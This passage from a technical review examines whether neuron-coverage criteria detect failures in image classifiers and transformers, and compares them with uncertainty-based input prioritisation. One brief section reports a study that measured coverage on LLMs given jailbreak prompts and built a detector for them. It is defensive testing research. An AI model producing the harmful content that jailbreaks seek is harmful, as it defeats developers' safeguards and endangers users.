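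In all of these suites, most failures come from attacks, so suites with a higher share of failing inputs also contain more altered images. A correlation with coverage could therefore be due to either the failures or the alterations. Separating the two requires altered inputs that the network still classifies correctly, which other experiments have included. Chen and colleagues also tested suites made only of ordinary test inputs, with 500 suites for each network at each size. At 1,000 inputs per suite, coverage had no moderate or strong positive correlation with the share of failing inputs for any of the 61 combinations of network and criterion, including those with surprise coverage. The correlation was weak and positive for 13 combinations, negative for three, and not statistically significant for 45.

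That result is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because random suites of the same size all contain nearly the same share of failures. The digit network gets about 1.3 per cent of its test images wrong, so each suite of 1,000 holds 13 failing inputs, give or take a few, and no score could correlate well with so little variation. But a tester who compares ordinary suites of equal size faces the same narrow range. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2021) counted distinct faults instead of failing inputs and also found that coverage rarely correlated significantly with them.

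## Experiments that separate failing inputs from merely unusual ones

Adversarial examples are both unusual and misclassified, so either property could explain a rise in coverage when a tester adds them to a test suite. Several studies have tried to separate the two explanations by also adding similarly altered inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

### How the control works

Take a test suite $T$, a set $E$ of altered inputs on which the network fails, and a set $N$ of similarly altered inputs on which it doesn't. The part of the rise in coverage that comes from errors is

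$$\big[\mathrm{cov}(T \cup E) - \mathrm{cov}(T)\big] \;-\; \big[\mathrm{cov}(T \cup N) - \mathrm{cov}(T)\big]$$

Suppose failing inputs raise coverage from 50 to 70 per cent, and unusual but harmless inputs raise it from 50 to 69. Only one of the 20 points is related to errors. A tester who sees the 20-point rise learns that the new inputs are unusual, but almost nothing about whether the network fails on them.

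For a fair comparison, the two sets should be the same size, come from similar starting inputs and contain alterations of the same strength. Strength is the hardest to match because many attacks keep altering an input until the answer changes, so a failing input has often changed more than one that kept its correct answer. This makes errors look more important than they are. A small difference between the sets is therefore good evidence against a criterion, but a large one may only mean that the failing inputs were altered more.

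### Older criteria on altered photographs

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) used such a control on three CIFAR-10 classifiers (ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV2) in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They recorded the coverage of the 50,000 training images, then measured how much each new set of images added to it. They made failing inputs by attacking the training images with Carlini–Wagner and PGD, and over 98 per cent of the attacks succeeded. They chose training images because the attacked versions still show the same subjects, so any rise in coverage can't come from new subject matter.

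Several criteria did badly even without the control. On ResNet50, the 10,000 ordinary test images raised neuron coverage (NC, at a threshold of 0.75) by 2.15 percentage points. The attacked images, though five times as many, raised it by 0.90 points with Carlini–Wagner and 1.43 with PGD. K-multisection coverage (KMNC) rose by 8.52 points with the test images and not at all with the attacked ones, because the attacks mostly pushed activations outside the training range, where KMNC doesn't count them.

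Boundary coverage (NBC), strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) and distance-based surprise coverage looked much better, since all three rose more with the attacked images. Yuan and colleagues suspected that these criteria were picking up the alteration and not the error. They took 1,000 random test images and altered them with the same two attacks, but in such a way that the network's prediction stayed the same. These are the results for ResNet50, with NBC and SNAC in percentage points and surprise coverage in newly covered buckets:

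| Images added | NBC | SNAC | Distance-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary test images | 0 | 0 | 146 |
| About 50,000 attacked with Carlini–Wagner, nearly all failing | 3.94 | 2.73 | 336 |
| 1,000 altered with Carlini–Wagner, prediction unchanged | 3.33 | 2.30 | 0 |
| About 50,000 attacked with PGD, nearly all failing | 13.83 | 23.22 | 785 |
| 1,000 altered with PGD, prediction unchanged | 0 | 0 | 463 |

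The Carlini–Wagner rows are the strongest evidence against NBC and SNAC. A thousand images that had not changed the network's answer raised NBC almost as much as about 50,000 failing images. On MobileNetV2 they raised SNAC slightly more, by 1.70 points compared with 1.62. The failing images should have raised both measures more, because there were far more of them and their alterations were, if anything, stronger.

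The PGD rows are harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues treat the zeros as a weakness of NBC and SNAC because 1,000 varied images should add some coverage. But a criterion that rose only with errors would also stay at zero, or the PGD images that kept their class may have changed too little to push any neuron out of range. Surprise coverage shows the reverse pattern. It stayed at zero for the harmless Carlini–Wagner images but rose more with 1,000 harmless PGD images than with 10,000 ordinary ones. All three criteria can therefore rise sharply without any new failures, although the kind of alteration that causes the rise varies.

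Random noise had a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues made 10,000 noisy copies of 100 test images, and these raised NBC on ResNet50 by 1.75 points, while the 10,000 real test images had not raised it at all.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues trace these problems to two habits of the older criteria. They treat each neuron separately, and they reduce its activation to a yes or no, such as "above the threshold" or "outside the range". Their alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how they vary together. It starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$ in a layer,

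$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - \mathbb{E}[a_i])\,(a_j - \mathbb{E}[a_j])\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test suite. The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. NLC adds up the absolute values for all pairs, divides by the number of pairs, and sums the results over the layers:

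$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \big|\varsigma^{\,l}_{ij}\big|$$

Here $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. In the earlier four-neuron example, inputs A and B produce similar activations and C produces very different ones. A suite of A and B has an NLC of about 0.004, and adding C raises it to about 0.048. NLC requires no threshold, and it depends on how much activations differ, not just on whether they differ.

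Looking at neurons jointly does not guarantee success. Sign-Sign coverage, an earlier criterion, checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can by itself flip the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Yan and colleagues tested it on 200 suites of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found a correlation of −0.54 between coverage and the share of adversarial images.

The NLC results matched Yuan and colleagues' predictions in every case. On all three networks, the failing images raised NLC most, the ordinary test images less, and the 1,000 harmless altered images least. However, the sets differed in size, which made this an easy test to pass. A covariance is an average, so 1,000 images added to 50,000 training images carry about 2 per cent of the weight, while 50,000 added images carry half, or 25 times as much. On VGG16, the failing Carlini–Wagner images raised NLC by 931 and the harmless ones by 36,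 a ratio of 26. Set size alone could account for most of that. The PGD ratios, between roughly 100 and 230, are too large for this explanation, but heavier alteration of the failing images might still account for them. Comparing sets of equal size would have been more informative.

### Objections to Neural Coverage

In their 2026 critique, Kim and colleagues argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion in the usual sense, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Add two more tests with activations of +5 and −5, and the variance becomes

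$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2 + 5^2 + (-5)^2}{4} = 62.5$$

The larger suite's score is more than a third lower, even though it contains every input from the smaller suite and may be better if the new inputs are interesting borderline cases.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and proposed updating the score only when a new input raises it, and ignoring the input otherwise. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two inputs are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25 after two tests and 62.5 after four. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on real data by shuffling the standard test images 20 times for each network and recalculating NLC. The gap between the highest and lowest values was 0.84 to 4.22 per cent of the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46 to 10.42 per cent on ImageNet. If the scores of two test suites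 differ by less than that, shuffling the tests could reverse their ranking.

NLC has no maximum either, and summing absolute values discards much of the structure in the covariances. Kim and colleagues compare two cases with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first case, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two, which have a covariance of 0 with each other. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 varies independently. NLC counts every covariance twice, so the absolute values add up to 16 in both cases and NLC can't distinguish them. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations spread over and equals 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. The determinant takes longer to compute, and they concede that it would not solve the problems of order and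 the missing maximum.

Summing over layers causes a further distortion, because a criterion meant to describe all the layers mostly reflects the last one. The last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total for every network and dataset that Kim and colleagues tried.

#### Should failing inputs raise coverage at all?

Yuan and colleagues judged every criterion by whether it ranked test suites in an order they had fixed beforehand: failing images first, then ordinary images, then harmlessly altered ones. Kim and colleagues reject that order. In conventional software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a broad suite that triggers none. A suite of only adversarial images might likewise deserve a low score, because it leaves normal use untested.

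They also deny that the harmless altered images are weak tests. Such images lie closer to the point at which the network changes its answer, and a later version of the network might get them wrong. To check this, they made 101 mutants, copies of a CIFAR-10 network with flaws deliberately introduced to mimic developers' mistakes, such as bad training settings. The ordinary test images exposed 44 mutants and the harmless altered images exposed 46. This is a fair counterexample to the assumption that the altered images must be worse tests, though a difference of two mutants is too small to establish that they are better.

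The same objection applies to variety. Kim and colleagues found that the variety in noisy copies of 100 images depends on which 100 are chosen, whereas Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such copies are less varied than the full test set. When Kim and colleagues chose the images at random, the histogram of activations stayed close to that of the full set, but it moved about 200 times further away when all 100 came from one cluster of similar images.

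These objections undermine the ranking that put NLC first, but not the control result for NBC and SNAC. Harmless images raised NBC almost as much as failing ones did, so a rise in NBC is poor evidence of failures, whether or not a good test suite should have high NBC.

#### NLC as a guide for generating tests

Kim and colleagues also accept the design of the other half of the 2021 study, which used coverage to steer a program that generates test images. They expect NLC to remain useful for this purpose, apart from its dependence on order. The program started with 1,000 test images and repeatedly altered them with changes such as rotation, blurring and different brightness. It tried up to 50 alterations of an image and kept the first one that raised coverage without changing the picture too much. Each run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

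When NLC guided the program, 8,716 of the 10,000 images it kept for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 were failing inputs, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 with random alterations. On ImageNet the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. The NLC-guided images were also more natural, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance. Results with the older criteria varied widely. On CIFAR-10, the program kept only ten images with NBC, eight of them failing, and none with KMNC.

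The random baseline was weaker than it should have been, because it skipped the check on how much the picture had changed as well as the coverage check. Another criterion, top-k neuron patterns, provides a better baseline. It counts the different combinations of highly active neurons, and on ImageNet almost every image produced a new combination, so using it as a guide was close to accepting any alteration that passed the check on the picture. This gave 7,190 failing images out of 10,000, far fewer than NLC gave. NLC therefore does seem to help a generator that can try many alterations, even though it is an unreliable score for a finished suite.

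### Noise and errors in language models

The experiments so far all used image classifiers. Ren and colleagues ran a larger version of the control on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates how strongly each one relates to the others. The study covered all three main designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 produce text one token at a time, and encoder–decoder models such as T5 read the whole input and then produce the output one token at a time. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

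Many criteria are too slow for models of this size, so Ren and colleagues chose seven that are fast enough: NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, NLC+ and causality-aware coverage (CC). NLC uses every input and can decrease, while NLC+ excludes inputs that would lower it. CC applies statistical tests to a test suite's activations to infer which neurons influence which others, and measures the share of the network's connections recovered this way. With three thresholds for NC and three section counts for KMNC, there were eleven settings. They treated the outputs of the models' attention and feed-forward modules as neurons and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a text.

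The classification tasks were sorting news stories, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For these, the researchers built three sets of 5,000 texts each:

- original test texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class;
- noisy versions of those texts, with small changes to letters or words, that the model still classified correctly;
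- adversarial versions that the model got wrong, made with three attacks that change letters, words or both.

For one pair of questions with different meanings, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change the model's output, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made the model classify the questions as equivalent.

Adding the adversarial texts to the originals raised nearly every criterion except NLC. On Llama-2, for example, one attack raised NBC from 0.450 to 0.675. The noisy texts had almost the same effect. Without that comparison, a study could have concluded that NBC detects errors. The table gives the increase in coverage from noisy texts, then from failing texts, with a p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability that failing texts would raise coverage by at least this much more than noisy texts if errors had no extra effect. Ren and colleagues calculated it from five random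 subsamples and treated values below 0.05 as significant.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 (0.002) | 0.024 / 0.026 (0.006) | 0.028 / 0.030 (0.035) |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 0.038 / 0.042 (0.005) | 0.028 / 0.029 (0.031) | 0.042 / 0.044 (0.016) |
| NBC | 0.216 / 0.221 (0.020) | 0.193 / 0.198 (0.007) | 0.208 / 0.199 (0.064) |
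| SNAC | 0.218 / 0.226 (0.019) | 0.194 / 0.201 (0.003) | 0.206 / 0.209 (0.021) |
| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 (0.248) | −0.007 / −0.013 (0.315) | −0.033 / −0.028 (0.622) |
| NLC+ | 0.025 / 0.018 (0.823) | 0.016 / 0.014 (0.588) | 0.005 / 0.012 (0.622) |
| CC | 0.001 / 0.006 (0.004) | 0.007 / 0.010 (0.008) | 0.005 / 0.006 (0.003) |

Across 33 comparisons (eleven settings with three designs each), coverage rose by a total of 2.757 with noisy texts and 2.849 with failing ones, according to the paper's results section. The average difference is 0.28 percentage points, and noise alone produced about 97 per cent of the rise. The abstract gives the difference as 0.32 per cent. The 0.28 figure is preferable because it follows from the stated totals, though the rounded entries in the paper's table give a difference of only 0.23. By any of these figures, errors add very little to coverage.

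Many of the differences are nonetheless statistically reliable. Ren and colleagues report p-values for 26 of the 33 comparisons (coverage barely moved in the other seven), and 16 are below 0.05. A low p-value means that the difference tends to recur in new samples, but it can still be too small to use. On encoder-only models, SNAC has a p-value of 0.003, but the increases are 0.194 and 0.201. A tester who adds 5,000 new texts and sees SNAC rise by about 0.2 can't tell whether the model got all of them right or all of them wrong. Individual p-values also warrant some caution. For NBC on encoder–decoder models, noise raised coverage more than errors did, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.064 for the opposite claim.

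Decoder-only models gave a more favourable result than the average. At a threshold of 0.75, failing texts raised NC more than twice as much as noisy ones, and CC about six times as much. These are the clearest signs in the study that some criteria react to errors themselves. But the absolute differences were only 2.2 and 0.5 percentage points, even though the added failing texts doubled the size of the suite. Ren and colleagues describe correctness as the only difference between the two sets, but an attack keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes. The failing texts may therefore contain more edits, which could also explain the larger increases.

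Adding failing texts to the suite lowered plain NLC, as the +10 and −10 example would suggest, and neither version of NLC distinguished errors from noise. NLC thus did poorly on text, though it had done best on photographs. Averaging over tokens may have reduced the effect of a single misspelt word, but it would have done so for every criterion.

All the failures in these controls come from attacks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* points out that adversarial inputs are often unrealistic, so a link between them and coverage would not imply a link between coverage and the inputs that networks get wrong in ordinary use. A failing but unaltered text may be less unusual than an attacked one, in which case coverage would give an even weaker signal of failure. No one has settled this with a comparison like that of Ren and colleagues.

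### Jailbreak prompts

For chatbots, a more important kind of failure is answering a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on four models with a suite of 1,500 everyday requests. They then added one of three sets of 500 prompts: paraphrases of those requests, plainly harmful requests of the kind that models usually refuse, or jailbreaks.

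In the models' attention layers, jailbreak prompts generally raised coverage the most and paraphrases much less. Zhou and colleagues conclude that NC and top-k coverage are fairly effective at recognising attacks. But two of the four models had no safety training, so jailbreaks had little to bypass, and jailbreak prompts still raised coverage more in those models. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because such prompts often use unusual templates and instructions. That novelty could also explain the results for the other two models. Testing this would require prompts with the same unusual templates that the model handled safely, which the study didn't include.

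Recognising unusual prompts can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues also built a detector that uses activations to distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy. If most strangely worded prompts sent to a chatbot are attacks, a filter for strange wording will catch many of them, but it won't necessarily identify which attacks succeed.

### Variety and guided generation in text

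Ren and colleagues found that coverage was much better at measuring how varied a test suite is. They compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites, one the same size and one larger, made by repeatedly altering a small subset of the originals. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger altered suite and then the smaller one. For classification, 26 of 33 combinations of model and setting gave this order, including every one for NBC, SNAC and CC. For translation and summarisation, 18 of 22 did.

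This is almost the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found with photographs, where NLC gave the expected order and most of the older criteria gave the highest score to the largest set of noisy copies. In the text experiments, NLC and NLC+ were the least reliable. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues measured how much a suite added to the coverage of the training data, while Ren and colleagues measured the coverage of each suite by itself. Ordinary test images add little to the training data's coverage, but noise produces activations that the training data did not. Ren and colleagues also took their expected order from Yuan and colleagues, so the objection that copies of a well-chosen subset can be nearly as varied as the whole applies here too.

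The results on class balance are less open to dispute. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama-2, NBC rose from 0.313 to 0.327 when the number of texts doubled within one class, but to 0.450 when the added texts came from another class. Yan and colleagues likewise found that NC in image classifiers rises with the number of classes. A team could use coverage to notice that a batch of unlabelled texts spans only a narrow range of topics.

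The last experiment used coverage to guide a program that generated new texts. The program started with 1,000 texts and replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words until it had produced 10,000 new texts. Texts that raised coverage went back into the pool for further changes.

| Guide | Failing texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
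| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 per cent, but its abstract and results give 4.56. The counts support the second figure, since a rise from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent is 4.56 percentage points, or about 29 per cent more failing texts than random changes produced. Nearly all of that gain depends on NBC and SNAC, since NC alone found only 15 extra failures. The paper gives one count per method and no measure of variation between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

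The comparison holds the number of texts constant but not the computing time. Using all three criteria took about 265 seconds for the classification tasks and about 7,700 seconds for translation and summarisation. Guidance that raises the share of failures saves labour if people have to check each text. If a program can check them, a team might find as many failures by generating more random texts in the same time.

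## Ranking experiments on finding failing inputs first

A score that doesn't distinguish good test suites from bad ones might still help rank unlabelled inputs, so that people label the likely failures first. To test this, researchers rank labelled inputs by the score without using the labels, then use the labels to check how early the failing inputs appear. Ordinary test data is enough, because the experiment needs only one set of inputs that includes some failures.

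In classification, ranking inputs by coverage has mostly worked no better than random order, and ranking them by output uncertainty has worked much better. Two large studies had conflicting results for distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA). In one of them, plain neuron coverage (NC) was best at finding errors in predicted steering angles.

### How to score a ranking

The usual measure is APFD, short for "average percentage of faults detected". For $n$ inputs, of which $k$ fail,

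$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{k\,n} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

where $o_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th failing input. Suppose a team ranks ten inputs, and the failing ones turn out to be at ranks 1 and 3. The APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 0.85. The name comes from ordinary software testing. In these experiments every failing input counts as a fault of its own, even if several have the same cause.

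Random order has an expected APFD of 0.5, because the average rank of a failing input is then $(n+1)/2$. Reversing a ranking turns an APFD of 0.3 into 0.7, so a result far below 0.5 means that the score carries information about failures but tends to rank failing inputs late.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't reach 1, since the failing inputs can't all be at rank 1. The maximum APFD is $1 - k/2n$ and the minimum is $k/2n$, or 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaled value is the chance that a randomly chosen failing input ranks ahead of a randomly chosen correct one. In the example, the failing input ranks ahead in 15 of the 16 pairs, so 0.85 becomes 0.94.

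APFD measures the whole ranking, but a team with a small budget labels only the top of it. In a set of 100 inputs with ten failures, a ranking that puts five failures at ranks 1 to 5 and the other five at ranks 96 to 100 has an APFD of 0.5, the average for random order. Another ranking that puts all ten failures at ranks 11 to 20 has an APFD of 0.85. A team that can label only ten inputs finds five failures with the first ranking and none with the second.

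### Total and additional coverage

Coverage describes a set of inputs, so testers need a rule for using it to rank them. Feng and colleagues used two rules from ordinary software testing. Ranking by total coverage sorts the inputs by how much each one covers alone. Ranking by additional coverage starts with the input that covers the most, then repeatedly picks the one that adds the most new coverage.

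In the earlier four-neuron example, inputs A and B both activate neurons 1 and 4, while C activates only neuron 2. Total coverage ranks A and B first, in either order, and C last. Additional coverage ranks A first, then C because it adds a neuron, then B. Additional coverage puts more variety near the top but takes longer, because after each pick the program has to recalculate what every remaining input would add.

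Additional coverage also runs out quickly. Feng and colleagues ranked the 10,000 MNIST test images for a digit network with 258 neurons, using NC at a threshold of 0.75. The first 22 images reached 84 per cent coverage, the most the whole set can reach, so the program ranked the remaining 9,978 by total coverage. The two rules had almost the same APFD, 0.384 and 0.385.

### DeepGini's original comparison

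Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with coverage on eight image classifiers. On the digit network, DeepGini reached a rescaled APFD of 0.984 in less than half a second. K-multisection coverage (KMNC) with 1,000 sections took more than nine hours and reached 0.599. When the researchers added adversarial images to the test set, DeepGini's score rose to 0.991 and NC's fell to 0.307.

DeepGini's lead is large, but some of the coverage figures seem to result from how the experiment was set up. Seven settings of three criteria all scored between 0.637 and 0.639, which suggests that most images tied and the program left the ties in some fixed order. Top-k coverage scored 0.023, close to a perfectly reversed ranking. But fewer than 100 images are enough to reach the maximum coverage on this criterion, and putting the rest in random order should give a score of about 0.5.

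The experiment also used surprise adequacy only as surprise coverage. The likelihood-based and distance-based versions both reached 0.658. Sorting the images directly by their surprise would have been a stronger competing method.

### A replication with 39 methods

Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison on a larger scale, testing DeepGini against 24 coverage methods, ten surprise methods and four other uncertainty scores. They wrote their own code without consulting the original, to avoid copying its bugs. They used three image datasets, MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, as well as IMDb film reviews, which a transformer classified as positive or negative.

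They trained the network for each dataset 100 times and ranked the test inputs separately for each copy, because training starts from random weights and results from a single copy can mislead. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) had found that surprise scores can be highly sensitive to this randomness.

#### Corrupted inputs instead of adversarial ones

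Each method ranked two test sets per dataset, one of ordinary inputs and one that mixed ordinary and altered inputs. Feng and colleagues had used adversarial examples for the mixture. Weiss and Tonella argue that this gives DeepGini an unfair advantage, since most attacks change an input only enough to make the network misclassify it. Suppose a network gives an image the class probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and an attack stops as soon as the second class wins, at (0.48, 0.51, 0.01). The image's DeepGini score rises from 0.04 to 0.51, and DeepGini ranks inputs with high scores first. Weiss and Tonella also object that attackers build such images from the network's own inner workings, so the images are a poor guide to the inputs the network will receive in normal use.

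They used corrupted inputs instead, which imitate ordinary damage and do not depend on the network under test. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used existing corrupted versions. For Fashion-MNIST, they added noise, blur, rotations and flips. For the reviews, they imitated typing errors, bad translations and wrong autocompletions, which replace a word with another that starts with the same three letters.

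The change made the task harder for DeepGini. Its APFD on the mixed MNIST set was 87.8 per cent, compared with more than 98 per cent in the original experiment with adversarial images. The studies also used different networks, so the type of alteration may not account for the whole drop.

#### Results on unaltered inputs

The table gives the average APFD, in per cent, on ordinary test data. The NC row uses a threshold of 0.75 and additional coverage. LSA is likelihood-based surprise, calculated separately for each predicted class.

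| Ranking by | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 43.8 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 26.6 |
| LSA | 87.5 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 55.8 |
| DSA | 92.5 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 1 minus top probability | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Random order (expected) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On MNIST, these percentages mean that the average failing image ranked about 180th of 10,000 with DeepGini, 750th with DSA and 5,600th with NC. Random order would put it at about 5,000th, so NC did slightly worse than shuffling the images.

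The columns aren't directly comparable because the networks fail at different rates. The CIFAR-10 networks got about 31 per cent of the ordinary images wrong, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 85 with the plain formula. DeepGini's 70.9 is therefore better than it looks, but still far from perfect.

Other coverage criteria did little better than NC. The highest score the paper reports for them on unaltered inputs is 60.1 per cent, for boundary coverage (NBC) on IMDb. Top-1 coverage scored 49.8 per cent on MNIST, about as expected when nearly all the images tie. This result supports the suspicion that the 0.023 in the original study came from its set-up.

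Surprise adequacy did much better than coverage on MNIST when the researchers ranked inputs by the surprise values themselves. When they turned DSA into surprise coverage and ranked by additional coverage, its APFD was only about 65 per cent, close to the original study's figure. The paper's description elsewhere of the coverage version as "just mildly inferior" doesn't fit this result. Ranking by surprise coverage favours inputs with many different levels of surprise, including low ones, so it makes sense that it finds failures more slowly than running the most surprising inputs first.

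In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) sorted the ordinary test images of several classifiers by surprise and measured accuracy as they added images, starting from either the most or the least surprising. Accuracy was lower among the most surprising images, which independently supports a link between surprise and failure. The study did not compare surprise with output uncertainty, and judging by Weiss and Tonella's figures, a tester who has the output probabilities would usually do better using them.

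#### Simpler scores do as well as DeepGini

Weiss and Tonella tested all 741 pairs of methods for statistically significant differences, correcting for the number of comparisons. Uncertainty scores based on the softmax probabilities beat the surprise and coverage methods by a wide and statistically significant margin. DeepGini, entropy and 1 minus the top probability did not differ significantly from each other. Their results on the reviews were identical because the three scores always rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes.

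Monte Carlo dropout, a more elaborate uncertainty score, had mixed results. It runs the network many times on the same input (200 in this study), switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and measures how often the answers disagree. On the mixed MNIST set it scored 90.6 per cent to DeepGini's 87.8, but on unaltered reviews it scored only 60.4 per cent. It took 221 seconds to rank an MNIST test set, compared with about one second for DeepGini, 17 seconds for NC and more than 17 minutes for DSA.

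#### Where activations did carry information

Some of the results for activation-based scores are better than the table suggests. On the mixed MNIST set, strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) reached 70.4 per cent, slightly above DSA's 69.7, compared with only 51.3 on unaltered MNIST. This is probably because SNAC detects the corruption. Corrupted images drive neurons above their training range more often than clean ones, and networks fail on them more often, so a score that ranks corrupted images first will also find many failures. KMNC reached only 29.8 per cent on the mixed set, probably because it ignores activations outside the training range and so ranks corrupted images last. On CIFAR-10 and the reviews, SNAC was no better than random order, even with corrupted inputs.

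NC's 26.6 per cent on IMDb is also too low to be a chance result. Reversing that ranking would give 73.4 per cent, practically the same as DeepGini. The network tended to get wrong the reviews that activated the fewest neurons, the opposite of what coverage-based ranking assumes. A tester could use this only by knowing in advance which way to rank the inputs, and the right direction varies. On the same reviews, NBC did slightly better than chance without being reversed.

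DeepGini had a higher average than DSA on all four datasets and both kinds of test set, though DSA came close on the mixed Fashion-MNIST set, at 71.5 per cent against 72.4.

### Fifteen selection methods with small budgets

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many failing inputs a team finds if it can label only 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. They compared 15 selection methods, including random choice, in 30 settings, each combining a network with a test set. In 22 settings, the network classifies digits, film reviews, or Android apps (as malicious or harmless). In the other eight, it predicts steering angles from road images.

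Thirteen settings use unaltered test data. In most of the others, half the inputs come from a shifted source, such as corrupted images, adversarial examples, apps from later years or reviews from another collection. A few settings instead change how common each class is.

The study averages the number of failing inputs over the four budgets, so the maximum score is 125. The classification and steering averages below for random choice and KMNC, and the classification averages for NC, are calculated from the study's results for each setting.

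| Method | Failing inputs found, classification | Failing inputs found, steering |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105.1 | does not apply |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | does not apply |
| Entropy | 58.6 | does not apply |
| Random choice | 15.6 | 38.3 |
| KMNC | 13.5 | 52.2 |
| NC | 8.6 | 66.1 |

In classification, both coverage criteria found fewer failing inputs than random choice. NC did much worse than random choice there, but much better in steering. The paper's averages combine the two kinds of task, which makes NC look only slightly better than random choice, at 23.9 against 21.6.

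NC's classification average depends heavily on one setting. On a test set that included adversarially altered apps, NC found 65.8 failing inputs, DeepGini 39.8 and random choice 11. Without this setting, NC's average would be 5.9. The figure of 11 for random choice is also inconsistent with the network's accuracy on this test set, which the paper lists as 57 per cent. At that accuracy, about 53 of 125 randomly chosen apps should fail.

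On film reviews, NC again did worse than random choice. For four different networks on unaltered IMDb reviews, selecting inputs by NC found between 0.25 and 7 failing inputs on average, while random choice found 18 to 24.5. Weiss and Tonella, a separate group using different networks, also found that IMDb reviews with high NC are unusually likely to be classified correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried budgets of 500 to 1,000 reviews on one IMDb network to see whether the ranking of the methods would change. Out of an average of 750 reviews, DSA found 610 failures, DeepGini 356, random selection 109 and NC two. The ranking was also largely stable across the different kinds of distribution shift.

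The study covers more kinds of data than Weiss and Tonella's, but its results are more exposed to chance. It tests one trained copy of each network, while theirs tests 100. Its statistical comparison within each setting uses only four numbers, one for each budget. It also counts failing inputs separately even if they share a cause, and DSA's lead shrinks when the researchers count groups of similar failures instead.

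### Neuron coverage on steering angles

The steering result is the strongest evidence in these experiments for using neuron coverage (NC) to find failing inputs. NC found 66.1 failing inputs on average, compared with 38.3 for random choice, and was in the statistically best group in six of eight settings.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the failure counts over eleven error tolerances from 0 to 25 degrees. At a tolerance of 0, almost every prediction fails, which adds about 11 failures to every method's average. Subtracting these leaves about 55 failures for NC and about 27 for random choice, so NC's relative advantage over random choice is larger than in the raw averages.

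NC found more failures than random choice on average even without adversarial images. It did best on the test set that contained them, with 122 failures out of 125, but on the four settings with unaltered road images it still averaged 53.8 failures, against 35.7 for random choice. On one of these four networks, however, NC found fewer failures than random choice (29.4 against 34.9), and on another LSA did better than NC.

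NC was also compared with fewer methods here, because DeepGini, entropy and DSA all need classes. All eight settings use road images and the same kind of prediction, and five share one network. The result is a good reason to try NC on similar steering networks, but it's weak evidence about regression in general.

### The disagreement over distance-based surprise

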